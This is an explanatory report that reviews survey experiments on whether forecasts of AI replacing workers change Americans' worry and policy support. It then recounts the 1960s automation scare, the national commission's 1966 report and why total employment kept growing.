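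Other surveys make it doubtful that Americans rejected near dates out of hand. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) includes a 2023 survey in which US adults expected human-level AI within five years, around 2028. In an earlier survey, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the public's forecasts overlapped considerably with those of respondents who had computer science or engineering degrees, who expected such machines sooner than AI experts did. People who already expected human-level AI by 2028 would have learned little from a text that dated it to 2026 or 2030, which could be another reason the near dates had no effect. One problem with this explanation is that the 2060 text should have reassured these people. Respondents also may not have connected "human-level AI" with a machine that does their own job.

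A direct test would be easy. Researchers could ask each reader how likely the forecast was to come true, then check whether the date changes that answer and whether readers who find the forecast more likely also worry more. They could also attribute the same date to different speakers. Until then, the believability explanation is a reasonable guess, and the result it is meant to explain might itself be due to chance.

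### Earlier experiments found the same split

In 2019, while at MIT, Zhang had already run three experiments on whether learning about the threat of automation would change Americans' views on trade and immigration, which people often blame for lost jobs. The reasoning was that workers who care about their livelihoods should turn their attention to machines once they learn that machines are the greater danger. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), respondents in all three experiments kept their views on trade and immigration and did not become more likely to support retraining. Zhang's own summary, published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also reports no increase in support for policies that would prepare workers for technological disruption.

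In a review of Zhang's study, the economist Colombe Ladreit notes that people who learned their own chances of losing a job to automation corrected their view of how much automation threatened American jobs. They did not change their views on redistribution, immigration or trade. Economic fear may influence these opinions less than many commentators thought, and Zhang suggested that people might feel threatened by immigrants for other reasons.

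*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) tested when information about automation stops having an effect. In the experiment, 2,977 US adults read a short newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer that planned to lay off a fifth of its more than 100,000 employees. The control group read that the company was restructuring, with no further explanation. In the automation group's version, a spokesperson added that new technologies were more efficient and that "we decided to automate part of our production with machines". A third group took a short quiz before reading the automation article and learned that the World Bank ranked the US government among the most effective in the world.

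Blaming automation for job losses had almost no effect on policy support. On an index combining support for retraining and financial help for laid-off workers, the automation group scored 0.002 standard deviations above the control group, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 0.08. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are.) Support for taxing and regulating firms, or for tariffs and limits on immigration, did not change significantly either.

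The null result is strong, but it answers a narrow question. Both groups read about mass layoffs, so the comparison measures only the effect of the stated cause of the layoffs, not the effect of reading about layoffs. Support also had little room to grow, since close to 75 percent of the control group already favored retraining and financial assistance.

The article did increase worry about other people's jobs. After reading that machines had caused the layoffs, respondents rated technology's impact on American workers 0.083 standard deviations more negatively than the control group did. Their ratings of its impact on their own job or career fell by 0.031, too little to distinguish from no change. Ladreit concludes that people become more anxious in general but do not feel personally threatened, so they do not ask for help. Polls show a similar gap between worry about jobs in general and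 worry about one's own.

The experiment does not establish that the two drops differ, because the estimate for people's own jobs is uncertain enough that the true drop could be as large as the one for American workers. Both effects are also small. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of about one point, 0.083 is a twelfth of a point. Ladreit chose the sample size to reliably detect effects of 0.13 or more, and when a study detects a smaller effect, the estimate is more likely to be too high.

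The wording of the question also matters, because Ladreit asked about the past, specifically what impact new technologies "have had" on respondents and on American workers. An article about a food company gives a dental hygienist no reason to change their answer about their own career. Readers who became gloomier about the country but not about their own job may have understood the article correctly.

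Ladreit's second explanation for the lack of demand for new policies is that people did not see automation as especially unfair. In the control group, 35.7 percent thought businesses were justified in replacing workers with better and cheaper machines, and the share was about four points higher in the automation group. A story about machines taking jobs can therefore make people more accepting of the machines, though this may have happened because the article gave the company a reason for the layoffs and the control group's version gave none.

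The average also hides some movement in both directions. Fewer than one in ten respondents thought the government was very efficient, and the automation article reduced their support for retraining and financial help. Ladreit suggests that people with faith in the government may see less need for additional measures. In the control group, respondents who said they had once lost a job to a machine were more likely than others to favor restricting immigration. In the automation group, that difference was smaller and no longer significant. Ladreit reads this as a sign that some displaced workers blame immigrants for job losses caused by machines. However, the drop between the two groups could be due to chance, so this finding needs a larger sample.

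Experiments like this often find no effect on policy views, but there are exceptions. Ladreit cites one by Nicole Wu in which a story about automation increased demand for limits on companies' use of new technology. In another, by Karen Jeffrey and Konstantinos Matakos, information about automation and inequality had little effect overall but seemed to change views on redistribution among people who had recently lost work. This suggests that warnings are more persuasive when they match the listener's recent experience.

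### What one reading can show

Menon and Zhang's respondents read one text once and answered immediately. The researchers acknowledge that a single survey cannot show how people's views change over time. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers suggest surveying the same people repeatedly, or testing reactions to specific AI systems instead of abstract forecasts.

The control group had also lived through more than a year of headlines about ChatGPT, and its members may have heard several forecasts like the ones in the texts. The experiment may therefore measure the effect of one more warning on people who had already heard several. People hearing the idea for the first time might react more strongly, but there were few of them in the United States in 2024.

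The experiment's timing also limits the result. In March 2024, readers could compare a forecast of AI replacing software engineers with chatbots that wrote short pieces of code, often incorrectly. AI systems have since become far more capable, and people reading the same two-year forecast today would have different experience of them. The experiment therefore shows only that a near date alone did not sway people when the technology did not yet make the forecast look plausible, and cannot settle whether it would still fail to do so.

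### The 2026 date has arrived

The 2026 group read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers across a wide range of professions within about two years. As of December 2026, that has not happened. AI has taken over much of the work of writing software, but engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses still do their jobs, and layoffs remained rare in 2026. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues were still modeling transformative AI as something that might happen between 2026 and 2030. In their mildest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030.

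Respondents who kept their old expectations after reading the 2026 text were therefore right about that date. Some may have been right for a bad reason, such as believing that AI would soon stop improving, which the past two years have contradicted. The outcome has little bearing on the 2030 text, whose date is still four years away. The three texts included a year but no probability. A forecaster who gave mass displacement a 5 percent chance by 2026 and a 30 percent chance by 2030 would have lost little credibility when it didn't happen by 2026. People who remember only "by 2026" now have a reason to doubt the next forecast.

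## Experiments with expert estimates and political messages

Menon and Zhang changed only the year in a warning about AI, and UC Merced reported that readers' support for policies stayed essentially the same. Other researchers have given people more information, such as a research finding, a risk estimate for their own occupation, or a politician's account of what is coming and what to do about it. Several of these messages changed what people believed or what they wanted from government, but few changed what people did or planned to do.

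### A research finding that reduced fear

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed 5,147 workers and job seekers aged 18 to 55 in the US and Germany in early 2019 for *The End of Work Feels Near*. More than half expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, and only about one in ten expected them to lower it. The economists thought this was too pessimistic, because most studies at the time had found that automation left total employment unchanged or slightly higher. They told a randomly chosen group that new technology does not necessarily reduce employment, since it can make firms more competitive and lead them to hire. They cited a study of 17 rich countries where hours worked had held steady as robots spread.

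Readers' worry about rising unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group. That is about as large as the difference in worry between Americans who trust the government and those who don't. Readers' worry about their own jobs fell by less, and that drop could be due to chance.

Another group learned from the same study that robots had shifted work from less educated to more educated people. The information had almost no effect, probably because about 90 percent of respondents already expected automation to affect people unequally. A warning that AI will cut jobs has the same problem in the US, where about seven in ten adults already believe it.

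The reassuring text did not change average support for any of four groups of policies. It also did not change people's willingness to retrain, or how much of a possible $1,000 lottery prize they promised to charity. But its effect on demand for government help varied with what respondents had believed before the experiment. Those who expected technological progress to raise the value of human work wanted less help after reading the text, while those who expected little change wanted somewhat more. Those who expected the value of human work to fall did not change their demands, although they became less worried about unemployment.

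Arntz and colleagues suggest that reassurance can make some people see less need for help, while others who had thought the problem too big for any government may now think a policy is worth trying. This explanation is a guess, and the evidence that reassurance moves people in opposite directions is thin. They cite a guideline from Haaland and colleagues that an experiment needs at least 700 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Splitting a group of roughly 1,300 into three by prior belief leaves at least two parts with fewer than 700 people.

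The experiment shows that evidence can calm people, but not that it can alarm them. It also predates ChatGPT, and Arntz and colleagues acknowledge that studies of past technologies reveal little about the effects of the latest AI.

### A risk estimate next to the worker's own guess

In spring 2022, Golin and Rauh (*The Impact of Fear of Automation*, 2022) asked 4,284 US workers and job seekers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was about 35 percent. Half the respondents then saw a risk figure for their occupation next to their guess, in red if the figure was higher than the guess and green if it was lower. The other half saw no figure.

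The figure was the average guess of workers in the same occupation, taken from a 2020 survey, not a forecast by specialists. Golin and Rauh told some readers that it came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, where economists had analyzed the survey, and told others that it was the opinion of people in similar jobs. They don't defend the figure as a measure of real risk, since they only needed it to shift people's beliefs.

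Readers wanted more redistribution the worse the news was compared with their own guess. Their support, measured on an index of taxes, basic income and unemployment benefits, rose by 0.22 standard deviations for every 100 percentage points by which the figure they saw exceeded their guess. Most gaps were much smaller. For a worker who guessed 20 percent and saw 40, the same estimate implies an increase of about 0.04 standard deviations, and a preferred average income tax rate only 0.4 percentage points higher.

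The effects were larger among workers whose figure was at least 50 points above their guess. They preferred an average tax rate about 4 points higher than the control group did, and their desired basic income rose by 77 log points, which would normally mean it roughly doubled. But many people want no basic income, and zero has no logarithm, so Golin and Rauh first added one dollar to every answer. On that scale, a move from nothing to $1,000 a month counts as 690 log points, so the average would also rise by about 77 log points if 11 percent of the group made that move and nobody else changed their answer.

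Good news had less effect. Workers who learned that their risk was lower than they thought did not want less redistribution, but very good news reduced support for government training programs and income support.

The bad news did not lead workers to plan to retrain or change occupation, but it did make them more likely to say they would join a union, by 9.3 percentage points among those who got the worst news. Golin and Rauh take this to mean that workers want to protect the jobs they have. The experiment suggests that fear of automation may not cause plans to retrain or switch occupations. An ordinary poll would have suggested that it does, because the most fearful workers in the control group were much more likely to report such plans. People who are insecure at work for other reasons may both fear automation and want to change occupation.

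Attributing the figure to experts did not make it more persuasive. The effect on redistribution was 0.31 standard deviations per 100 points when the figure came from people in similar jobs and 0.14 when it came from Oxford economists, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How far people moved toward an expert estimate

Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in the Bank for International Settlements working paper *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, tested how much an expert estimate changes people's forecasts of job losses. In May and June 2024, they asked about 4,100 full-time employees in the US and Japan, mostly in office and professional jobs, what share of jobs in general generative AI would replace. The median guesses were 10 percent within one year, 20 percent within five and 30 percent within ten. Each employee was then randomly assigned to read that a well-known study estimated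 AI could replace either 14 percent or 47 percent of current jobs, and guessed again.

The researchers fitted this equation:

revision = β₀ + β₁ × (expert figure − first guess) + β₂ × first guess + controls + error

The two figures were 33 points apart. For two people who made the same first guess but saw different figures, β₁ is the share of that gap that appears between their second guesses, so it would be 1 if both fully accepted the figure they saw and 0 if both ignored it. For the ten-year forecast, β₁ was 0.07 in the US and 0.11 in Japan, which means the second guesses were about 2.3 and 3.6 points apart. For the one-year forecast, they were at most about one point apart. Nearly half of the Americans and 59 percent of the Japanese did not change their ten-year forecast.

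People who were unsure of their first guess revised it more. Among Americans, β₁ for the ten-year forecast was 0.15 for those without much confidence in their answer and about 0.05 for confident ones. This fits Bayes' rule, under which new information should count for less when someone already has good grounds for an opinion.

There were also good reasons to be cautious about the figures. Respondents did not learn who had made the estimates or when the jobs would disappear. The original researchers had estimated exposure, not job losses, but Aoki and colleagues wrote "replaced" because they thought respondents might interpret "exposed" in different ways. Respondents who discounted the 47 percent were therefore doubting a stronger claim than the original study had made.

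In Japan, 75 percent of those who saw the higher figure were willing to use generative AI at work, compared with 70 percent of those who saw the lower one. In the US, the share was 63 percent in both groups. Willingness to learn about the technology did not clearly change in either country. Aoki and colleagues estimate that raising a Japanese worker's one-year forecast by one point makes them 4.9 points more likely to want to use AI. That effect seems implausibly large, because it is based on attributing the whole difference in willingness to a very small change in forecasts. The higher figure may instead have made AI sound powerful enough to be worth trying.

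Americans who raised their forecasts became more likely to expect weaker demand for their own occupation, but no more likely to want to use AI. The same information can therefore make workers in one country eager to use AI and workers in another more pessimistic about their jobs.

### A politician's speech and a petition

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Most read a short speech by an invented politician, while a control group read nothing. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future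 uncertain and promised to do both. Respondents could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about what they had read.

In the control group, 64 percent thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6. The share of people who gave job losses as a reason rose by 12.1 points after the pessimistic speech. But no speech significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job within five years.

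Respondents could then choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches, or decline to sign any. In the control group, 45 percent were willing to sign. The optimistic speech reduced this share by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced speech by 3.5, while the pessimistic speech had no significant effect. The balanced speech thus made people more likely to want the government to act but less willing to sign a petition asking it to.

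The optimistic speech mainly made people less likely to sign the pessimistic petition, perhaps because it calmed them. The balanced speech made people less likely to sign the optimistic petition, presumably because it reminded them of the risks. In both cases some people stopped wanting to sign any petition, mostly those who had no clear opinion about AI and jobs beforehand. Signing a petition requires taking a side, and a speech that challenges a half-formed opinion or presents two sides may leave people less sure which one to take. Battiston and colleagues found a similar pattern in policy views, where the speeches weakened existing opinions more than they strengthened them. For example, the pessimistic speech raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists.

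The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential," fits the optimistic and balanced speeches but not the pessimistic one, the closest to a real warning. That speech neither encouraged people to sign nor discouraged them.

Almost 43 percent of respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did. Part of the drop was due to the survey's design. The polling company would not allow a link next to the question, so respondents saw it only at the end and had to leave the survey for another website to sign. The researchers could not match signatures to speeches, so they could not tell whether the pessimistic speech changed how many people signed. Of the signatures, 52 percent went to the balanced petition, 36 percent to the pessimistic one and 12 percent to the optimistic one.

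When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the groups' policy views no longer differed. Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had collapsed in the meantime, and either event could have outweighed the effect of a speech that people had read once.

### Are everyday risks more persuasive than catastrophic ones?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared messages about six AI risks: job loss, harm to children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). It tested three messages on each theme. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. In every question, they saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those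 about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

People had to choose between messages, so the experiment could rank them but not measure how persuasive they were. One of the 18 would have come first even if none had persuaded anyone. The experiment also had no control group and did not record whether anyone took action. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which shows that a theme's rank can depend heavily on the wording of a single sentence. The paper also argues for building a public movement around everyday harms, so its conclusion that such harms are the best themes deserves a more independent test.

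Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read headlines about AI causing catastrophe, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, while a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which include bias, misinformation and job losses. One experiment suggested that they made people see the impact of immediate harms as smaller, but a larger one did not replicate this. In the largest experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophes whichever headlines they had read.

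Jobs may be a more compelling subject than extinction, but talk of extinction doesn't seem to reduce worry about jobs. People who warn about unemployment therefore have little to gain from silencing those who warn about catastrophe.

### Is it the number, the reason or the remedy?

Golin and Rauh gave people a number to compare with their own guess, Arntz and colleagues gave a reason, and Battiston and colleagues' politician proposed a remedy. Any of these might explain why their messages had more effect than a warning that changes only the date, which includes none of them.

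| Experiment | What people read | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | An expert forecast for 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Concern about technological unemployment, modestly | Support for policies |
| Arntz and colleagues | A finding that automation need not cut employment | Worry about unemployment, down 0.15 standard deviations | Average support for policies, plans, donations |
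| Golin and Rauh | A risk figure next to the reader's own guess | Support for redistribution, intention to join a union | Plans to retrain or switch occupation |
| Aoki and colleagues | An estimate that AI could replace 14 or 47 percent of jobs | Ten-year forecasts, by a few points | Plans to learn about AI |
| Battiston and colleagues | A pessimistic speech with a promise to protect workers | Demand for intervention, up 6.7 points | Willingness to sign a petition, sense of personal risk |

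Telling people their own risk from automation seems to shift their beliefs, but not always their political views. Participants kept their views on redistribution in Zhang's earlier experiments but changed them in Golin and Rauh's.

Giving reasons has also had mixed results. Arntz and colleagues backed both of their messages with evidence from the same study, but only the surprising one had much effect. The newspaper article in Ladreit's experiment explained that a company was replacing workers because machines were more efficient, but support for helping the workers did not rise.

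The evidence that offering a remedy makes a warning more persuasive comes from the pessimistic speech, which paired the forecast with a promise to protect workers. No group read the forecast alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the forecast from that of the promise. Respondents also answered the question about intervention right after reading a politician promise it, so some may have been repeating the speech. All three speeches raised support for redistribution, regulation and education by similar small amounts. If the promise had been what mattered, the pessimistic speech should have raised support for such protective policies much more than the optimistic one. The clearest difference was that people favored taxing robots more after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one.

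The contrast between the date that failed and the number that worked may also partly reflect the size of the experiments, which affects how precisely they can measure small changes. When opinion is split 64 to 36, a rise of 6.7 points is about 0.14 standard deviations. Menon and Zhang's experiment could probably have detected an effect that large by comparing everyone who read a forecast with the control group. It could not have detected Golin and Rauh's effect for a typical worker, which was around 0.04 standard deviations.

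A better explanation is that messages have the most effect when they contradict what people already think. Golin and Rauh's clearest results came from workers who learned that their risk was higher than they had guessed, and Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic speech mostly changed the views of optimists. A general warning of job losses contradicts few people's expectations. This does not fully explain why giving a date failed to persuade people, since few Americans in 2024 are likely to have had a firm view on whether AI would replace workers by 2026 or 2060. A nearer date may have contradicted their expectations but seemed too unlikely to believe.

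Support for some policies may also have little room to grow. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the public already supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income, while economists prefer targeted measures such as retraining. Researchers may also ask about the wrong policies. Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2021) found in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* that workers in Spain who worried about technology wanted the government to slow it down but showed little sign of wanting more compensation. An experiment that asked only about benefits would have missed this. But Menon and Zhang did ask about limits on automation, so this omission cannot explain their result.

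Support for policies can change even without fear. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 British adults and had some of them use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the control group and viewed the technology more favorably, but they became more supportive of progressive social policies.

A proper test would vary the number, the reason and the remedy separately in one experiment. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a plan in June that would isolate the effect of the reason. About 1,500 people would watch one of three videos, explaining how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated topic in economics. The researchers would also record whether people sign up to improve their skills, which is closer to real behavior than asking whether they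 would.

### Why belief seldom leads to action

One reason people who expect AI to cost jobs might do nothing about it is that other problems seem more pressing. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 57 percent of about 10,000 people surveyed in five countries were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, but that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, cites a Fox News poll in which at most 1 percent of Americans named AI when asked to give the most important issue in their own words.

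Another reason is that people don't see their own job as a political matter. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected a threat to their own employment with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. But Golin and Rauh's respondents did not plan to retrain when they learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. Bad news may also lead people to withdraw from politics. For every 100 points by which the risk figure exceeded the worker's guess, the share not intending to vote in the next presidential election rose by about five percentage points.

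People may also doubt that acting would achieve anything. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which a conversation with an AI system made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. How much people learned from the conversation was strongly associated with how much their attitudes changed, but not with whether they acted. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems competed with professional fundraisers for real donations. One approach was to give concrete facts about what a single donation would achieve, which earlier research had found effective at prompting political action. Forecasts of unemployment describe the danger in detail but rarely explain how one signature or vote would reduce it.

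*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested messages about climate change written in the voice of someone living in the future, in some cases the reader's own child. The letters stirred emotions but did not make people more willing to act. Climate change and job loss are different problems, but the result is a reason to doubt that a more vivid or frightening account of unemployment would make people more willing to act.

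People who do want to act have few politicians to support. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation barely appeared in party platforms or in parties' social media posts in Europe and the US. They suggest that parties avoid committing themselves because nobody knows who will benefit or lose from the technology, and because public opinion on it is too moderate for a party to gain much by taking an extreme position. According to *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, it remains an open question whether parties will take up voters' wishes about AI and work.

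*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* offers the simpler explanation that not enough people have lost their jobs to AI yet. Its author predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. The author admits the threshold is arbitrary, but the general idea fits Jeffrey and Matakos' finding that information about automation seemed to matter more to people who had recently lost work. If this explanation is right, weak responses to warnings are poor evidence of how people would respond to layoffs.

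The same essay notes that calls to stop building data centers were growing, and cites an argument that local objections to construction explain this better than fear of AI does. Neighbors can ask a planning authority to refuse a particular data center, but a forecast of lost jobs gives people nothing so specific to oppose.

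## The automation warnings of the 1960s

Between about 1961 and 1966, Americans had an earlier scare about machines taking jobs, and unemployment was high enough to make it plausible. The unemployment rate rose from 5.0 percent in June 1959 to 7.1 percent in May 1961, after a recession, according to the economist Timothy Taylor's *Automation and Job Loss* (Conversable Economist, 2014). In February 1961, *Time* magazine published "The Automation Jobless", in which a business professor called automation the country's second most important problem, after peace. That May, in the speech where he proposed a moon landing, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for a program to retrain several hundred thousand workers, partly because of automation.

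### Who warned, and what they forecast

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the boldest forecasts of what machines would be able to do. In a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell, he said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes the passage. In *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965), he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do".

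Simon and the economist Robert Heilbroner disagreed about demand, which turned out to matter more than the machines. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) recounts that Simon expected the typical family to earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, by early in the twenty-first century, and to find uses for all of it. Heilbroner scoffed that at the same growth rate the figure would reach $224,000 a century later, and that surely people would stop wanting more before then.

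The social scientist Donald Michael made the fullest case for alarm in *Cybernation* (Michael, 1962), a word he coined to cover both automatic machinery and computers. He argued that factory workers would lose their jobs first and that service work could not absorb them because machines were entering services too. The Census Bureau had needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 but only fifty in 1960. Michael expected middle managers to lose their jobs next, because much of their work consisted of routine decisions. He also expected that within two decades, machines outside the laboratory would match most middle-level employees at original thinking.

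John Snyder, president of the manufacturer U.S. Industries, was among the most quoted advocates of the view that machines were replacing 40,000 workers a week, according to *Machines Haven't Licked Man Yet*, a *Detroit Free Press* article (Robinson, 1965). His company also sold such machines, and Michael's report describes one of them, the TransfeRobot, a $2,500 robot arm that oiled clocks and handled typewriter parts.

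Snyder's figure of 40,000 jobs a week, or about 2.1 million a year, matches the number that ordinary productivity growth would have eliminated if nobody had bought any of the extra output. Output per hour was rising by about 3 percent a year, and 3 percent of a labor force of 70 million is 2.1 million. At the slower 2 percent growth rate of the decades before 1947, the same calculation would have given 27,000 a week.

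In March 1964, a group of activists, professors and technologists calling itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent an open memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The three revolutions were in automation, weapons and human rights, but the memorandum was mostly about automation. Its signers forecast almost unlimited productive capacity alongside steadily rising unemployment, and proposed large public works, low-cost housing and public transit to ease the change. *Own the Machine*, a 1964 article in *Life*, called them "far-out thinkers" and reported their view that a job crisis was making the system of work and wages "no longer viable".

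Not everyone who worried about unemployment blamed it mainly on machines. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes a split between "structuralists", who thought automation was the chief cause, and "expansionists", who blamed weak demand for goods and services. Walter Reuther, head of the autoworkers' union, stood between them. The disagreement mattered for policy because weak demand called for tax cuts or public spending, while structural unemployment called for retraining or, in the view of the most pessimistic, an income without work.

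### What the public believed

Polls from the period are weak evidence of whether these warnings persuaded anyone. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian Andrew Meade McGee describes an "automation panic" in the press and among the public, but newspaper coverage doesn't measure how many people expected to lose their jobs. A commentary published by FEE, a free-market group, apparently in the 1950s, cites a poll of more than a thousand factory workers, who favored using more new machines. A 1963 survey found that Americans thought of the computer as awesome but useful.

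Neither result shows whether people expected fewer jobs, since a worker can like better machines and still fear them. Eva Mueller's *Technological Advance in an Expanding Economy, 1967* came closer by asking workers how machine changes had affected their own pay, promotions and steadiness of employment. Their answers give little evidence of what they expected, so nobody can calculate a personal-general gap for the 1960s to compare with today's.

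Politicians, at least, took the danger seriously. Congress passed a retraining law in 1962 and created a national commission on automation in 1964. In the recent experiments, warnings hardly changed support for such measures, but in 1961 more than five million people were out of work, which was a reason for retraining whatever had caused the unemployment.

By early 1965 much of the press had changed its mind. Robinson called automation "a surprisingly tame pussycat", and *Notebook*, an angry reply in the socialist magazine *Dissent*, complained that *Look*, *Fortune* and *The New York Times* had all played down the danger within days of one another. Few people on either side had good data, and the sociologist Daniel Bell, who sat on the new commission, told Robinson, "Nobody knows a damn thing about it".

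### The commission's answer

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress had fourteen members, among them Reuther, the head of IBM, the inventor Edwin Land and the economist Robert Solow. In its February 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission rejected both complacency and the claim that the country was close to a glut of productivity that would make paid work obsolete.

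The commissioners began by checking whether technological change had sped up. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 2 percent a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2 percent a year since. Much of the acceleration came from farming. Outside farming, growth had risen only from 2 to 2.5 percent a year. They concluded that change was faster but that no sharp break had occurred, and they expected none in the next decade. They did not claim to know whether the computer was more revolutionary than electric power.

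The next step was arithmetic. If each worker produces more every year and more people want jobs, output has to grow fast enough to employ them all, less whatever people take as shorter hours. Using the Commission's figures for the late 1960s:

required growth = productivity growth + labor force growth − fall in hours

2.8 + 1.9 − 0.4 = 4.3 percent a year

Between 1953 and 1960 the economy grew by only 2.4 percent a year, and unemployment rose. After 1960 growth averaged more than 4.5 percent, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. Machines kept improving throughout both periods. The Commission considered this the best evidence that weak demand had caused the high unemployment.

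The recovery also gave evidence against the structuralist argument that uneducated workers could no longer do the available jobs. During 1965 the unemployment rate of people with eight years of schooling or less fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent, while that of college graduates fell only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent. If the structuralists had been right, growth should have helped graduates and left the rest behind. The commissioners compared the labor market to a queue, in which employers start with the applicants they like best and go further back only when they need more workers. Education affects a person's place in the queue, and total demand determines how far back employers go.

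Having rejected the alarm, the Commission still proposed a great deal of help:

- a public employment program, starting with about 500,000 jobs at a cost of $2 billion, for people who could not find other work;
- a guaranteed floor under family income, perhaps through a negative income tax, which pays money to people whose earnings fall below a set level;
- fourteen years of free public education;
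- a national computer system to match workers with jobs, and permanent aid for families who moved to find work.

People who disagreed about whether automation would end work could thus agree on similar remedies. Taylor notes that the proposals looked fairly extreme by 2014 standards. Three union leaders on the Commission thought its report lacked urgency, while two businessmen thought it gave technology too little credit.

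### What happened to the forecasts

Unemployment fell for most of the decade. These are the official annual averages, in percent:

| 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | 1968 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Robinson recalled forecasts from 1957 and 1958 that unemployment would reach 10 percent in 1965. The actual rate was less than half that. Factories, which were expected to suffer most, had added more than a million production workers in the three years before he wrote. AGIRecord, a website that tracks such forecasts, notes that when Simon's twenty-year forecast period ended in 1985, no machine could do arbitrary human work and AI research had stalled.

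The Vietnam War helped lower unemployment in the late 1960s, because military spending raised demand and the draft took young men out of the labor market. But about two-thirds of the fall in unemployment from 1961 to 1969 had happened by 1965, when the American buildup was only beginning. The jobs created by war spending also support the expansionists' explanation, since they came from higher demand, though the war makes the decade a poor model of peacetime.

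The expansionists correctly dismissed warnings of a technological catastrophe, but they were overconfident about managing the economy. The Commission assumed 3 percent unemployment in its projections to 1975 because it believed the government could keep demand high enough. The actual rate that year was 8.5 percent, after a jump in oil prices and a deep recession, and inflation made it harder to stimulate the economy. This did not vindicate the automation warnings, since productivity growth had slowed by then.

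### Why total employment grew

Between 1947 and 1965, average output per hour rose by 81 percent, and total employment rose by nearly 22 percent. The economist David Autor gave the standard explanation in his 2015 essay *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, arguing that observers see the jobs a machine removes but tend to miss how it raises demand for other work.

Automation eliminated fewer jobs than the warnings predicted, partly because when machines make something cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere. A General Motors executive told the *Detroit Free Press* in 1965 that whenever the company cut the hours needed to build a car, it seemed to add something that required new hours, such as tilting steering wheels. General Motors employed only 4,000 fewer people in 1964 than in the record year of 1955.

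New kinds of work matter too. The same newspaper reported that the government's dictionary of occupations had listed about 17,500 job descriptions 25 years earlier and would soon cover some 30,000 occupations, including computer programming. Some of the increase must come from dividing old jobs into finer categories, but computer programming was not a paid occupation in 1940.

Machines can also make the remaining human tasks more valuable. General Motors had one skilled tradesman for every ten production workers soon after the war and one for every six by 1964, because the new equipment needed maintenance. Autor's best-known example, taken from the economist James Bessen, is the bank teller. Michael had expected machines that recognized fingerprints to eliminate tellers. When cash machines spread, each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of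 them. The number of US tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, while their work shifted from counting cash toward serving and selling to customers.

This protection can end. The number of tellers fell by roughly a third in the decade or so after 2010, as customers moved to banking on their phones. Once people no longer wanted to visit branches, banks had no reason to hire more tellers just because branches were cheaper to run.

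### Trades for which the warnings were right

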